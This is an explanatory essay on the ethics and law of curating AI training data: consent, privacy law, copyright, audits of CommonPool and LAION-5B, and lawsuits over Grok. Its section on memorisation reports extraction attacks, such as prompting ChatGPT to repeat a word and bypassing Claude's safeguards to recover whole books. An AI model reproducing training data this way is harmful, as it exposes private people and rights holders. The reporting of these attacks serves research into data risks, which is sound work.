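# Responsible Curation of AI Training Data: Consent, Provenance and Documented Harm

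## What does a data curator do, and what does the law leave open?

Training data is the text, images, audio or other records from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. Much of it comes from the open web, such as blog posts, product photos, forum discussions and family albums. Curation is choosing, collecting, filtering, labelling, documenting, releasing and maintaining a collection of such records, and a curator is the person or organisation that does this. Few curators of large collections ask the people in them for permission first. Responsible curation concerns what curators owe those people, including what the law does not require.

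Privacy law, copyright law and research ethics rules each settle some of the questions a data curator faces. The easiest way to see how many they leave open is to follow a single picture into a real dataset.

### A photograph's route into CommonPool

In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) released CommonPool, a pool of 12.8 billion images, each paired with a short text, and invited other researchers to compete at picking the best subset for training. They also published a datasheet, which states the dataset's purpose, contents, permitted uses and how it was collected. Outsiders therefore know far more about CommonPool than about most datasets of its size.

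Suppose that in 2016 a hired photographer takes a picture of a guest, Anna, laughing at a wedding. Anna is the data subject, the person the record is about. The photographer probably owns the copyright. The photographer's studio puts the picture on its website to attract customers, which makes the studio the uploader. The company that runs the website is the site host, and it has its own terms on automated copying. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) divides the roles this way and notes that a data subject may neither know of an upload nor have agreed to it. One person can also hold several roles. If Anna had posted a selfie on her own blog, she would have been the data subject, copyright owner and uploader.

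The archiver comes next. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that practises web scraping, the automatic collection of web pages in bulk, and publishes a snapshot about once a month. A recent snapshot holds around 3 billion pages, according to *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper on an earlier dataset whose method CommonPool's curators followed. CommonPool's curators went through the snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and extracted every image link that came with alt-text, the description a website attaches to a picture for people who cannot see it. If the studio wrote "Anna laughing at the Miller wedding, Bristol", that line becomes the caption, so the dataset pairs Anna's name with a picture of her face.

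| Step | What the curators did | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Pulled links and alt-text from the snapshots, removed repeated pairs | about 88 billion |
| Download | Tried about 40 billion of the links | about 16.8 billion |
| Content filter | Dropped obscene or threatening text and sexually explicit images | about 13.6 billion |
| Test-set check | Dropped near-copies of images in the competition's tests | about 13.1 billion |
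| Sampling | Drew a random subset | 12.8 billion |

Whether Anna's picture gets through these steps depends mostly on luck. The curators tried fewer than half of the links, and fewer than half of those yielded an image. The content filter screens for obscenity, threats and sex, so an inoffensive picture of an identifiable woman passes. The test-set check protects the competition, because a model trained on the test images would score too well.

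Face blurring is the measure aimed directly at her privacy. An algorithm marks a box around each face it detects, and the download software blurs the area inside it. In the curators' own comparison, the algorithm detected about 91% of faces, against about 94% for a commercial system from Amazon. Users can switch the blurring off. Hong and colleagues observe that anyone who wants to extract the faces can also use the boxes to find them.

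The curators then released a table without the images. Each row holds a link, a caption and some technical details, and Hugging Face, the distributor, hosts the table. Anyone who wants the images runs a script that scrapes each one again from its original address. If the studio deletes Anna's picture in 2024, a user who runs the script in 2025 will not get it from that address. A copy someone made in 2023 remains, and so does the caption with her name in the table. By the time Hong and colleagues wrote, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. Some of those users are model developers, who train a model on the pairs. Model users then type a request and get a picture back. None of these people has had any contact with Anna.

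Gadre and colleagues were open about much of this. Their datasheet said the pool very probably contained sensitive data (personal data whose exposure can do special harm), and Hong and colleagues later confirmed this, finding passport numbers among other examples. Gadre and colleagues also wrote that they had notified nobody. They described the pool as a research artefact and called its use in deployed software "incredibly irresponsible". But the licence they chose for the table permits commercial use, so a company can ignore the warning without breaching the licence.

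### Privacy law in Europe

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers any information relating to an identifiable person, with no general exemption for information that is already public. Anyone who collects or stores such information needs a legal basis. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national privacy regulators sit, explained how these rules apply to scraping in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted on 7 July 2026.

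The European Data Protection Board thinks consent, the obvious legal basis for scraping personal data, will seldom be available. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), this is because a scraper has no direct relationship with the people in the data and can rarely identify them to ask. The Board adds that nobody consents to scraping merely by putting something online. Private companies therefore tend to rely on "legitimate interest", which holds only if they meet all three of its conditions.

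A company that wants Anna's picture for an image generator must first name a legitimate interest, which is a low bar. According to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), building a chatbot that assists users qualifies, and the developer of a general-purpose model may point to a broad commercial or scientific aim. The company must then show that it could not reach its aim with less personal data. The Board suggests that narrow collection criteria may be crucial to this step, which is a problem for anyone who starts from nine years of web archives. Finally, the company must pass a balancing test, in which Anna's interests and rights must not override its own interest. The factors include how private the data is, whether she could reasonably expect the use, whether she is a minor, and how easily she could still exercise her rights afterwards. On the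 last factor, the Board says that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training.

PPC Land recounts two of the Board's worked examples. In one, a developer gathers public voice recordings to build a voice generator, adds no protection, and fails the test. In the other, a developer of a text system will generally pass if it uses only freely accessible sources where people plainly made the content public themselves, leaves out works that copyright law protects from such use, guards against the model reproducing its training data, and lists its sources in a public notice. Anna's case falls between these two. Her picture is freely accessible, but the studio, not Anna, made it public, and it shows her face.

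Safeguards can tip the balance. The EDPB recommends that companies filter out categories such as location and bank data, skip websites that clearly oppose scraping or mainly serve minors, publish up-to-date lists of sources, offer an opt-out, and delete or disguise identities as early as possible. Companies must also tell people individually what they are doing unless that would take disproportionate effort. It probably would for twenty years of posts by people without direct identifiers, but not for a closed group of 5,000 people whose names and email addresses are in the data. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission interpreted the law as putting private messages off limits altogether, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026).

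The EDPB's draft covers only scraping by private entities, so it offers no guidance to a public university that assembles a pool like CommonPool, though it does to a company that downloads the pool. The draft also leaves out data brokers who scrape and hold datasets without training models, and the US advocacy group EPIC objected to that omission in October 2026. Public consultation closed on 30 October, and in mid-November the EDPB still listed only the first version.

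The law may change before the guidance is final. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states announced a common position on changing the GDPR, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their text would state explicitly that developers may process personal data for AI without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest. Companies often rely on that basis already, and the change would end a legal dispute about it, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The privacy campaigners of noyb, in *AI* (2026), read the text as giving the company's interest automatic precedence, so that the balancing test would lose its force. The text is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

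### Privacy and copyright law in the United States

Several American states exempt "publicly available" information from their privacy acts. California's act gives residents the right to learn what a business holds about them and to have it deleted, but it binds only for-profit businesses above thresholds such as $25 million in yearly revenue. It also exempts information if a business reasonably believes that the person or widely distributed media lawfully made it public. Oregon's act also covers nonprofits and has a similar exemption. Hong and colleagues note that California's exemption does not cover material that someone shared with a restricted audience, or biometric information that a business collected without the person's knowledge. Still, they think the exemption could put large parts of CommonPool outside these laws. For Anna, the outcome would depend on whether a wedding studio's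 website counts as widely distributed media, since she did not publish the picture herself.

Copyright protects the photographer but not Anna, because she did not take the picture. American law permits some copying, called "fair use", without the copyright owner's consent. In 2025, in a suit that authors had brought against the AI company Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that the company had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. On 20 July 2026, another judge approved a settlement of 1.5 billion dollars, about 3,000 dollars for each of more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

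Whether this settlement pays an author depends on how the company acquired the book. An author whose book the company had bought in a shop would get nothing, even if the model learned just as much from it. One trial judge's ruling and a settlement do not fix the law for the whole country, but they give curators a strong reason to record how they obtained each copy and a much weaker reason to ask authors about training.

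### Where ethics review stops

Scientists who study people normally also need approval from an institutional review board before they begin. In the US, the Common Rule requires this for federally funded research on human subjects. It covers researchers who interact or intervene with living people, or who obtain identifiable private information about them. Scraping involves no contact with people and copies material that is already public, so most scraped data falls outside the rule's definition of human subjects research or qualifies for an exemption. This reflects the idea that public information carries minimal risk because one more reader adds little to the danger. That is reasonable for a historian using a newspaper archive, but much less convincing when a team copies billions of pages and makes them searchable.

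Even if a board does take up such a project, under the Common Rule it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the study's risks. It therefore should not refuse the project because of what image generators might one day do to illustrators or to people who look like Anna. A company that takes no federal money may not need a board.

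In CommonPool's datasheet, Gadre and colleagues answered the question about ethical review by repeating the LAION-5B team's reasoning. That team had judged review unnecessary because they "do not intervene with the people depicted in the data" and the data was public. Gadre and colleagues added that ethics reviewers for the conference NeurIPS had found no serious issues with LAION-5B, that their own safety measures were stricter, and that nobody had conducted a formal ethics review of CommonPool. In December 2023, eight months after CommonPool's release, LAION-5B went offline because a researcher had found child sexual abuse material in it. One datasheet doesn't show how often curators skip review, but the same argument could be used to skip it for any dataset taken from public pages, whatever those pages contain.

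### Four principles, and two cases that pull law and ethics apart

When neither the law nor review boards settle a question, writers on data ethics often borrow principles from medical ethics. In 1979, the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for doctors and medical researchers, and each is relevant to Anna's picture.

- **Autonomy** means that people should decide for themselves about what concerns them. Anna never got the chance.
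- **Non-maleficence** is the duty not to harm. Filters and face blurring serve it, as far as they work.
- **Beneficence** is the duty to do good, and CommonPool's curators have a real claim here. Most comparable datasets were secret, and theirs let outsiders study how the choice of data shapes a model.
- **Justice** requires a fair division of burdens and benefits. Anna carries a risk, while developers and their customers get the model.

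The principles can conflict. If the curators had kept CommonPool private, Anna would have been safer from strangers, but Hong and colleagues could not have audited it.

The law can permit uses of data that many privacy scholars would object to. If a Californian posts a portrait of herself on an open blog for friends and other visitors, and a university laboratory adds it to a training pool, California's privacy act does not stop the laboratory, because it is not a business. The picture is also very likely "publicly available" under the act. Many privacy scholars would still object that choosing to have readers is different from choosing to be training data.

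The startup ROSS Intelligence had the opposite problem. It built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters publishes in its Westlaw database. A trial judge ruled against ROSS in February 2025, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges held that copyright protects the headnotes, a conclusion that Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises as a disservice to fair use. Thomson Reuters had a business to defend against a rival, but headnotes summarise public court opinions and don't reveal anyone's face, illness or home address. Harm to data subjects alone would therefore give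 no reason to forbid ROSS's use of them.

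## What harm from training data has been documented?

Anna's wedding picture may be in CommonPool, and some image generator may have learned from it. Three kinds of evidence bear on the separate question of whether this has harmed her. Auditors find private or abusive material in a dataset. Researchers prompt a trained model until it reproduces some of its training data. Doctors, courts or police sometimes confirm that a particular person has suffered.

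The evidence that training sets contain such material is very strong. The evidence that models can reproduce their training data is also strong, though most of that evidence concerns famous or often-copied works. Almost nobody has traced an identified person's injury to a training set, and the best-known attempt is a lawsuit whose claims no court has tested.

### What auditors found in CommonPool

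In April 2025, Hong and colleagues downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool, a random sample of 12.8 million image-text pairs, or one in every thousand, because the full pool was too large for them to store. They used the curators' software with its default settings. About a fifth of the links no longer led to an image.

Even 12.8 million pairs are too many for people to read, so the team used software to narrow the search. One program extracted any writing inside the pictures as text. Presidio, a Microsoft tool, then searched this text and the captions for personal details such as names, addresses and card numbers. It flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images, but it also wrongly flagged random strings of digits as bank accounts. The team therefore treated its results as leads and counted a document as personal information only after looking at it,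 which makes the counts low but fairly trustworthy.

Researchers found images in CommonPool of credit cards with full names and security codes, American driver's licences, Social Security numbers, passports from several countries and birth certificates. One Social Security number was in a military document that a social media account in the same person's name had posted. CommonPool linked to a copy on another image host, so deleting the post would not have removed the picture from the pool.

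Other pairs exposed people through a combination of details. In 142 of them, a full name appeared with the person's sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. Many of these people were celebrities or clergy, but one was a high-school student at a queer event who had given the photo to a news site for an article. Another picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. (Hong and colleagues altered details in the examples they published, so that readers could not find the people.)

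Some of the exposed information was hidden in the image files' metadata. Cameras can record the time, place and owner's name there, and many people upload the files without knowing this. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags. The team checked 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. If that share holds for the rest, roughly 29 million images in the full pool reveal exactly where they were taken.

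The team made its most careful count for résumés, narrowing the candidates in stages:

| Stage | Images left |
|---|---|
| Text in the image mentions a résumé, CV or cover letter | 3,770 |
| The link still works | 3,634 |
| The document is legible and not an obvious fake | 805 |
| The person demonstrably exists | 168 |

In the last stage, the team looked for a LinkedIn profile or news report under the same name that shared at least three details with the résumé, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. They found 168 matches in a sample that was a thousandth of the pool, which scales to about 168,000 in the whole pool. Allowing for sampling error, they put the number between 136,000 and 200,000, and "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range.

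The real number of résumés is probably much higher, because the search covered only English terms and its last stage excluded people with private profiles or no profile. If most of the 805 legible documents are genuine, the pool holds closer to 800,000 résumés. Many of the confirmed résumés gave a phone number and a postal address, and some also disclosed a disability, a criminal record or a passport number. A few included other people's details, such as the birth dates of the applicant's children or the contact details of referees.

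The sample reflects the pool as it stood two years after release, when many links had died, and a random thousandth is too small to measure very rare items reliably. Hong and colleagues therefore present their figures as lower bounds. They show that the pool contains a large amount of private material, but they did not investigate whether anyone had misused it.

### Why face blurring missed 100 million images

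CommonPool's face detector had a recall of 90.53%, meaning it found about 91% of real faces. Its precision, the share of its detections that really were faces, was 75.87%. Low precision spoils some pictures by blurring things that are not faces, while low recall leaves some people's faces visible.

Even with a recall of about 90%, the detector would miss many faces in a large dataset. In a dataset of one billion faces, it would find 905.3 million, miss 94.7 million, and draw about 288 million boxes around other things. Amazon's detector, with 93.75% recall, would still miss 62.5 million faces, and a detector with 99% recall would miss 10 million.

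Hong and colleagues measured the failure by running Amazon's detector on 100,000 random images and picking out the 1,445 in which it detected a face and the curators' detector did not. They looked at each one and found a human face in 854, a drawing or cartoon in 357, and no face in 234. At 854 per 100,000, the full pool of 12.8 billion images would contain about 109 million with human faces that the curators' detector missed. The team's range is 100 to 119 million.

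This figure is also a lower bound, because it leaves out faces that both detectors missed and group pictures in which the curators' detector found one face but missed another. But most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels (20 by 20), and a stranger would struggle to recognise anyone from so little.

A caption can identify a person even when their face is too small to recognise. Of the 854 images, 52 came with a name and 155 with a location, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. Scaled up to the full dataset, the 52 would become roughly 7 million images with an unblurred face and a name. The missed faces were also darker on average than the ones the detector caught. The team says this may be because such software is known to work less well on darker skin, though poor lighting would produce the same pattern.

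Blurring does little for Anna even when it works. Her caption still says who she is and whose wedding she attended.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

Research by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory prompted LAION-5B's withdrawal in December 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he began that September after someone in the field told him they had seen worrying keywords in the image descriptions of a public dataset. American law does not allow most institutions to view child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even to verify it, so his team had to find the images without looking at them.

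They did this with hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from a file. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it catches only exact copies. PhotoDNA, another Microsoft tool, computes a "perceptual" hash that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes from images that experts have already confirmed as abuse, so a match points to a known image.

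The team started with images that LAION's safety classifier had tagged as "unsafe" and checked them with PhotoDNA. They also searched for pictures that resembled the matches, because abuse images often come in series that PhotoDNA's lists only partly cover. They sent the matches and new candidates to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection for confirmation.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports "many hundreds" of known instances, plus many new ones that outside parties verified. 404 Media reported the study's totals as 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts had validated 1,008. That is about one confirmed image for every 5.8 million entries. It is illegal to possess even one such image, however small the rate. Thiel told 404 Media that people who had downloaded the full dataset without extraordinary precautions "absolutely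 have CSAM".

The confirmed figure is reliable because each image passed an outside check, but it is too low. The researchers called it "a significant undercount", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. PhotoDNA recognises only known images, and the team concentrated on images that LAION's classifier had already flagged. LAION removed 2,236 links before re-releasing the dataset.

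Curators could not have avoided the problem by skipping disreputable websites, because some of the links led to Reddit, Twitter, Blogspot and WordPress. Thiel's team scanned only LAION-5B for this study, so there is no reason to think the problem was unique to it. Another dataset, CommonPool, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B.

### Is it an injury to be in a dataset?

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still deny that they show harm. Anna does not know that her picture is in a table of links, and it may never affect her. A thief could have found a credit card number on the web page where it originally appeared. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a model will not necessarily leak personal information in its training data, and they did not trace any theft or stalking to CommonPool.

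Privacy scholars reply that exposure is itself a harm. Public information can still be scattered and hard to find, and this "practical obscurity" protects people. Gathering it into one searchable table removes that protection. A locksmith who secretly keeps copies of his customers' keys has wronged them even if no burglary follows, and they would be right to change their locks. People can likewise replace an exposed credit card, but they cannot replace a face or a date of birth.

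People whose data is collected also lose control over what happens to it. One person found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked to have them taken down. A member of the LAION team answered that the website hosting them was responsible, because the curators "are not hosting any of these images". No thief or insurer is known to have used the records, but the person had learned that strangers could download them and that the curators would not remove the link.

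The reply is convincing for medical records, identity documents and home addresses. It is weaker for the roughly 113,000 pairs in the audit sample that mention celebrities, many of whom sought publicity. The sceptic's argument fails for CSAM because the picture records a crime, the child never agreed to any audience, and every new copy gives more people access to it.

### When models reproduce their training data

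A developer trains a text model by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts the next word well. The model does this mostly by learning general patterns, but it predicts some passages best by storing them, which researchers call memorisation. Extraction means recovering the stored material. Researchers typically give a model the start of a text or the caption of a picture, collect its output, and compare it with the training data.

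Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2, an early text model from OpenAI, could reproduce passages from its training data. They had it write hundreds of thousands of passages and picked out 1,800 that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 of these matched the training text word for word, and some included people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

Two years later, Carlini and others turned to image generators. They took the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in Stable Diffusion's training data, gave the model each picture's caption 500 times, and found about a hundred near-copies, including photographs of identifiable people. They found so few even though they had chosen the pictures most likely to be reproduced. Hong and colleagues add that later researchers recovered training images without using the captions, by training Stable Diffusion a little further.

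Also in 2023, a team that included Carlini asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and began to output training text. For about $200, the team recovered more than 10,000 passages, some of which contained personal information.

In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained GPT-type models on random strings, which a model can learn only by heart, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 200 studies, misleadingly describes this figure as the amount that models "leak". At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store at most about 3.6 gigabytes. Developers train such models on many terabytes of text, so a model cannot store the great majority of records word for word.

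Language models memorise some of the books they are trained on far more completely than others. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost entirely, while the large models they tested had not memorised most books. In January 2026, a Stanford team including Cooper published *Extracting books from production language models*, which tested commercial systems by giving each one the opening of a book and repeatedly asking it to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 returned 70.3%, without the team trying to bypass either system's safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8%, but only after the team had bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%.

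All four companies have since released newer models, so these percentages do not describe today's products, but they do show that whole books can be recovered from a model despite its safeguards. It is less certain what they imply for Anna, because Harry Potter is on the web in many copies and quotations, while her caption may be there only once. Repetition makes memorisation much more likely, but some of the passages extracted from GPT-2 had come from a single document, so rare text can still be memorised.

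Removing personal information before training should help, but perhaps not in proportion to the amount removed. Hong and colleagues cite recent evidence that when developers remove some of it, a model may memorise some of what remains. A curator who filters out 90% of the phone numbers cannot assume that the risk to the other 10% stays the same.

### Identified victims and the lawsuit against xAI

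Identified people have won money over training data. The Anthropic settlement, however, compensates authors for pirated copies and not for any injury to a data subject. The most serious claim of that kind so far concerns Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. (The company became SpaceXAI in July 2026, after a merger with Musk's SpaceX, according to Michigan Public (2026).)

On 26 August 2026, a woman identified in court papers as Jane Doe sued xAI in federal court in San Jose. Her abuser began abusing her when she was of pre-school age and made pictures and videos to distribute online, where they have circulated since at least the early 2000s. According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train*, she is an identified victim in an FBI programme that notifies her when images of her surface, so there is little doubt about who she is or what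 she has suffered. Her lawsuit is about the further harm from xAI, and her lawyers want to include thousands of other victims.

Doe alleges that xAI used images of her abuse to train Grok. Reports of the complaint offer little direct evidence for this. One plausible inference is that xAI has probably taken in any abuse images users posted on X, Musk's social network, because X's terms treat public posts as training material. Outsiders cannot check xAI's training data as Thiel checked LAION-5B, which anyone could download. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) describes the suit as apparently the first to accuse xAI of training on CSAM.

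Doe separately alleges that Grok has generated new sexual images of her. This claim is easier to check, because investigators can find the pictures and compare them with her. She says that material showing her has turned up in press investigations, takedown requests and criminal cases. She also claims that xAI feeds Grok's output back into training, which could create a cycle of new abuse images, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026).

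Proof of one claim would not prove the other. xAI could have trained on Doe's images without Grok ever reproducing them, and Grok can produce a sexual image of someone who was never in its training data if a user uploads a photo of her. The law firm Lieff Cabraser alleges that this happened in a separate suit against xAI, which it amended in July 2026. One of its clients says that her stepfather used Grok to turn a family photograph of her at age 11 into about 7,000 explicit images, which he traded with other offenders. If so, her injury came from Grok's output, not from the use of her images in training.

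For the same reason, a model's ability to make such images does not show what its developer trained it on. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that the plaintiff in another suit argues that Grok could not make its deepfakes if xAI had filtered sexual and abusive content out of its training data. That may be right for sexual content in general, but a model trained on lawful pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two without having been trained on CSAM. Thiel's group thought that the abuse images in LAION-5B probably influenced models trained on them, and that repeated pictures of the same victims made matters worse, but it did not measure the effect.

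xAI did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment on Doe's suit. In January 2026, Musk had written that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made more than 3 million sexualised images over 11 days around the New Year, at least 23,000 of which appeared to show children. xAI says that it sent more than 73,000 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in 2026 and that these led to at least 244 arrests. None of this settles what was in the training data.

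The July suit also names Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and the connection to a dataset is much better established in its case. Developers trained Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, which Thiel confirmed linked to CSAM. The plaintiffs' lawyers also allege that the dataset was "known to contain CSAM" when Stability AI trained early versions on it. Thiel's report came out more than a year after Stable Diffusion was first released, so the lawyers will need other evidence of what the company knew. They would also have to connect the linked images to what happened to their clients.

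### Workers who label and screen disturbing material

The clearest medical evidence of injury concerns the workers who label training data, rather than data subjects. A developer building a filter for violent or sexual material usually needs thousands of examples that people have read or viewed and labelled.

In January 2023, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing firm Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled passages about child abuse, torture and suicide for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour. All four workers it interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them. They described reading 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. OpenAI said such labelling was necessary to keep violent and sexual content out of training data. Four interviews are too few to show how common the harm was, but they do establish what the job involved.

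In December 2024, the *Guardian* reported on medical assessments of a larger group, former moderators who had screened Facebook posts in Kenya for the same outsourcing firm. Of the 185 people suing over the work, 144 volunteered for an examination, and a psychiatrist at a Nairobi hospital diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all of them, severe in 81%. Because these were claimants who had volunteered, and there was no comparison group, the results cannot be reliably generalized to other moderators. The claimants had screened posts for a social network, not for a training set, but the tasks are so similar that labelling for AI is unlikely to be much safer.

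Data on the annotation industry as a whole are poor. Chen and colleagues relay estimates that there are more than 450,000 annotators and prompt-raters worldwide, that their median pay is 2.10 dollars an hour, and that the price of annotation tasks fell 17% between 2022 and 2024. They also mention symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress among people who label graphic or hateful text. They give each finding one sentence and do not explain how it was measured, so the figures are at best a rough indication.

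These injuries complicate the case for cleaner datasets, because removing abusive material protects the people in it but may involve paying someone else to look at it. Hash matching reduces this exposure, because an expert's judgement on one picture applies to every later copy. It cannot help with pictures that nobody has classified, and in Thiel's study someone at the Canadian centre still had to look at those.

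## If something is public, may it be used without asking?

Curators who skip consent usually defend themselves by saying the data was public. The LAION-5B and CommonPool teams gave this reason for not seeking ethical review. In *The Great Scrape*, the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog (2025) found the same defence at OpenAI and at Clearview AI, a company that scraped more than three billion photographs to build a face-recognition tool for police. The defence sometimes works in law, because several American privacy acts exempt public information, but it is much weaker as a moral argument, as a post in a support forum shows.

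Suppose Ruth writes in an open online forum for relatives of people with alcohol addiction. She uses a nickname. Her brother Owen, a primary school teacher, has started drinking again after a year sober, and she wants to know how other families coped. She attaches a picture of him at the party for his sober year. Anyone can read the page without an account, a few dozen people do, and several reply. Some time later a crawler copies the page, and a curator puts it in a training set. The argument that the curator did nothing wrong runs like this:

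1. Ruth chose to publish the post.
2. By publishing it openly, she accepted that anyone may read it.
3. A model that trains on the post only reads it, along with a great many others.
4. So the curator did not need to ask.

Nobody needs a journalist's permission to read an article, learn from it or tell a friend about it. But the argument that anything public may be used without asking depends on an unstated assumption. It treats permission to read something as permission to put it to any use.

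### The person in a post often did not write it

Ruth published the post, but most of what it reveals is about Owen. If publishing amounts to consent, only Ruth consented. People's data is often published by someone else. Solove and Hartzog note that schools, employers, journalists and other organisations post a great deal of the personal data on the web. For example, the child in the hospital bed whose picture was in CommonPool certainly did not write the caption.

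A curator whose dataset repeats what Ruth had already made known about Owen cannot put all the blame for any wrong to him on her. Someone who passes on a colleague's secret at work is not excused by having heard it from the colleague's sister, because repeating it brings it to people who would otherwise never have known. The argument from publicity therefore covers, at best, what people write about themselves, and a file of scraped forum posts does not mark which posts those are.

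### What a Creative Commons licence permits

Some curators look for permission in the licence. Creative Commons publishes standard licences that copyright owners use to let anyone copy and reuse their work, usually on conditions such as naming the author. If Ruth's forum puts all its posts and pictures under such a licence, a curator might conclude that the picture of Owen is free to use. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, call this the "Creative Commons loophole" and say some datasets rely on it.

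Ruth took the picture, so she owns the copyright and can let others copy it. She cannot sign away Owen's privacy, because it isn't hers. The current Creative Commons licences, version 4.0, do not grant privacy or publicity rights. The licensor gives up only the rights of this kind that she holds herself, and only as far as reuse requires. If Ruth had uploaded a picture of herself, the licence would somewhat weaken her own complaint, but it does not weaken Owen's.

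Andrews and colleagues support their point with a legal claim that is too broad. They write that images containing faces are biometric data under the GDPR, a category that the law protects especially strictly when companies use it to identify people. But under Recital 51, one of the explanatory notes that precede the GDPR's articles, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them with specific technical means that allow the unique identification or authentication of a person. A face-recognition company does this when it converts Owen's picture into a template for matching. A curator who stores the picture beside a caption probably does not, nor does software that finds a face only to blur it.

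The correction makes little difference to Owen. A picture that identifies him is still personal data, and a copyright licence is not a legal basis for using it under the GDPR. Ruth's words are a bigger legal problem than her picture because they concern his health. The GDPR relaxes its ban on processing such data if the person it describes has "manifestly made" it public, but Owen has made nothing public.

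### Three meanings of "public"

In 2016, a group of Danish researchers released data they had scraped from the profiles of nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including answers to questions about drug use and sexual preferences. They made no attempt to anonymize it. When critics objected, one of the researchers replied that the data was "already public". In *The Public Information Fallacy*, Hartzog (2019) uses this case to show how people treat the word "public" as permission to use data. He argues that they take it to describe an objective fact, although it has no settled meaning in law or policy.

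Hartzog finds three broad uses of the word "public". It can describe how exposed something is. Ruth's post is public in that no password protects it, but few people know of it, and Owen's drinking is of no interest to society. "Public" can also mean that an authority has decided to open something to everyone, as when a legislature opens court files after considering the risks. No authority has made such a decision about the forum. Often "public" just means "not private", which makes the defence circular, because a curator who calls the post public in this sense has assumed what is in dispute.

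So anyone may read Ruth's post, but only in the sense that nothing stops them. Hartzog does not conclude that everything online is private. He grants that the Super Bowl half-time show is public by almost any definition, and that good journalism and research often depend on information about people who did not volunteer it. He wants anyone who relies on the word "public" to state which meaning they intend and defend the value judgement behind it. He also suggests considering how obscure the information was and how much people trusted those they shared it with.

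### Practical obscurity

In 1989, the US Supreme Court recognised that obscurity can protect people's privacy. In a case brought by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, journalists had asked the FBI for its compiled records of individuals' criminal histories. They argued that nobody could have a privacy interest in the records because the information in them was already public. The Court disagreed, seeing a "vast difference" between what someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place.

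Ruth's forum has the same kind of protection. She mentions the town where Owen lives in one post, the name of his school in another, and the month he spent in a clinic in a third. A stranger learns very little from any one of these posts. But someone who has the whole forum in one file can search for her nickname, combine the three facts and identify him in a few minutes. Hong and colleagues see this loss of privacy in scraped datasets generally.

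Practical obscurity is a better objection to releasing a dataset than to training on one. If the curator publishes the dataset, strangers can search it, and Owen's position is close to that of the people in the FBI's files. He is much less exposed if a company keeps its copy private and trains a model on it. The FBI organised each summary around a named person, whereas a model is unlikely to memorise a post that appears only once in its training data.

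### Is training only a kind of reading?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has described scraping as "simply machine-automated web browsing", which records the same information a human visitor could record by hand. Solove and Hartzog reply that scale changes the nature of the activity. Nobody could have built Clearview's database by saving pictures one at a time, so automation created a danger that manual copying did not pose.

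Clearview is a convincing example, but its product exists to identify people, so it is not evidence that a chatbot trained on a billion pages endangers the people in them. The number of pages is not enough to explain how training differs from reading.

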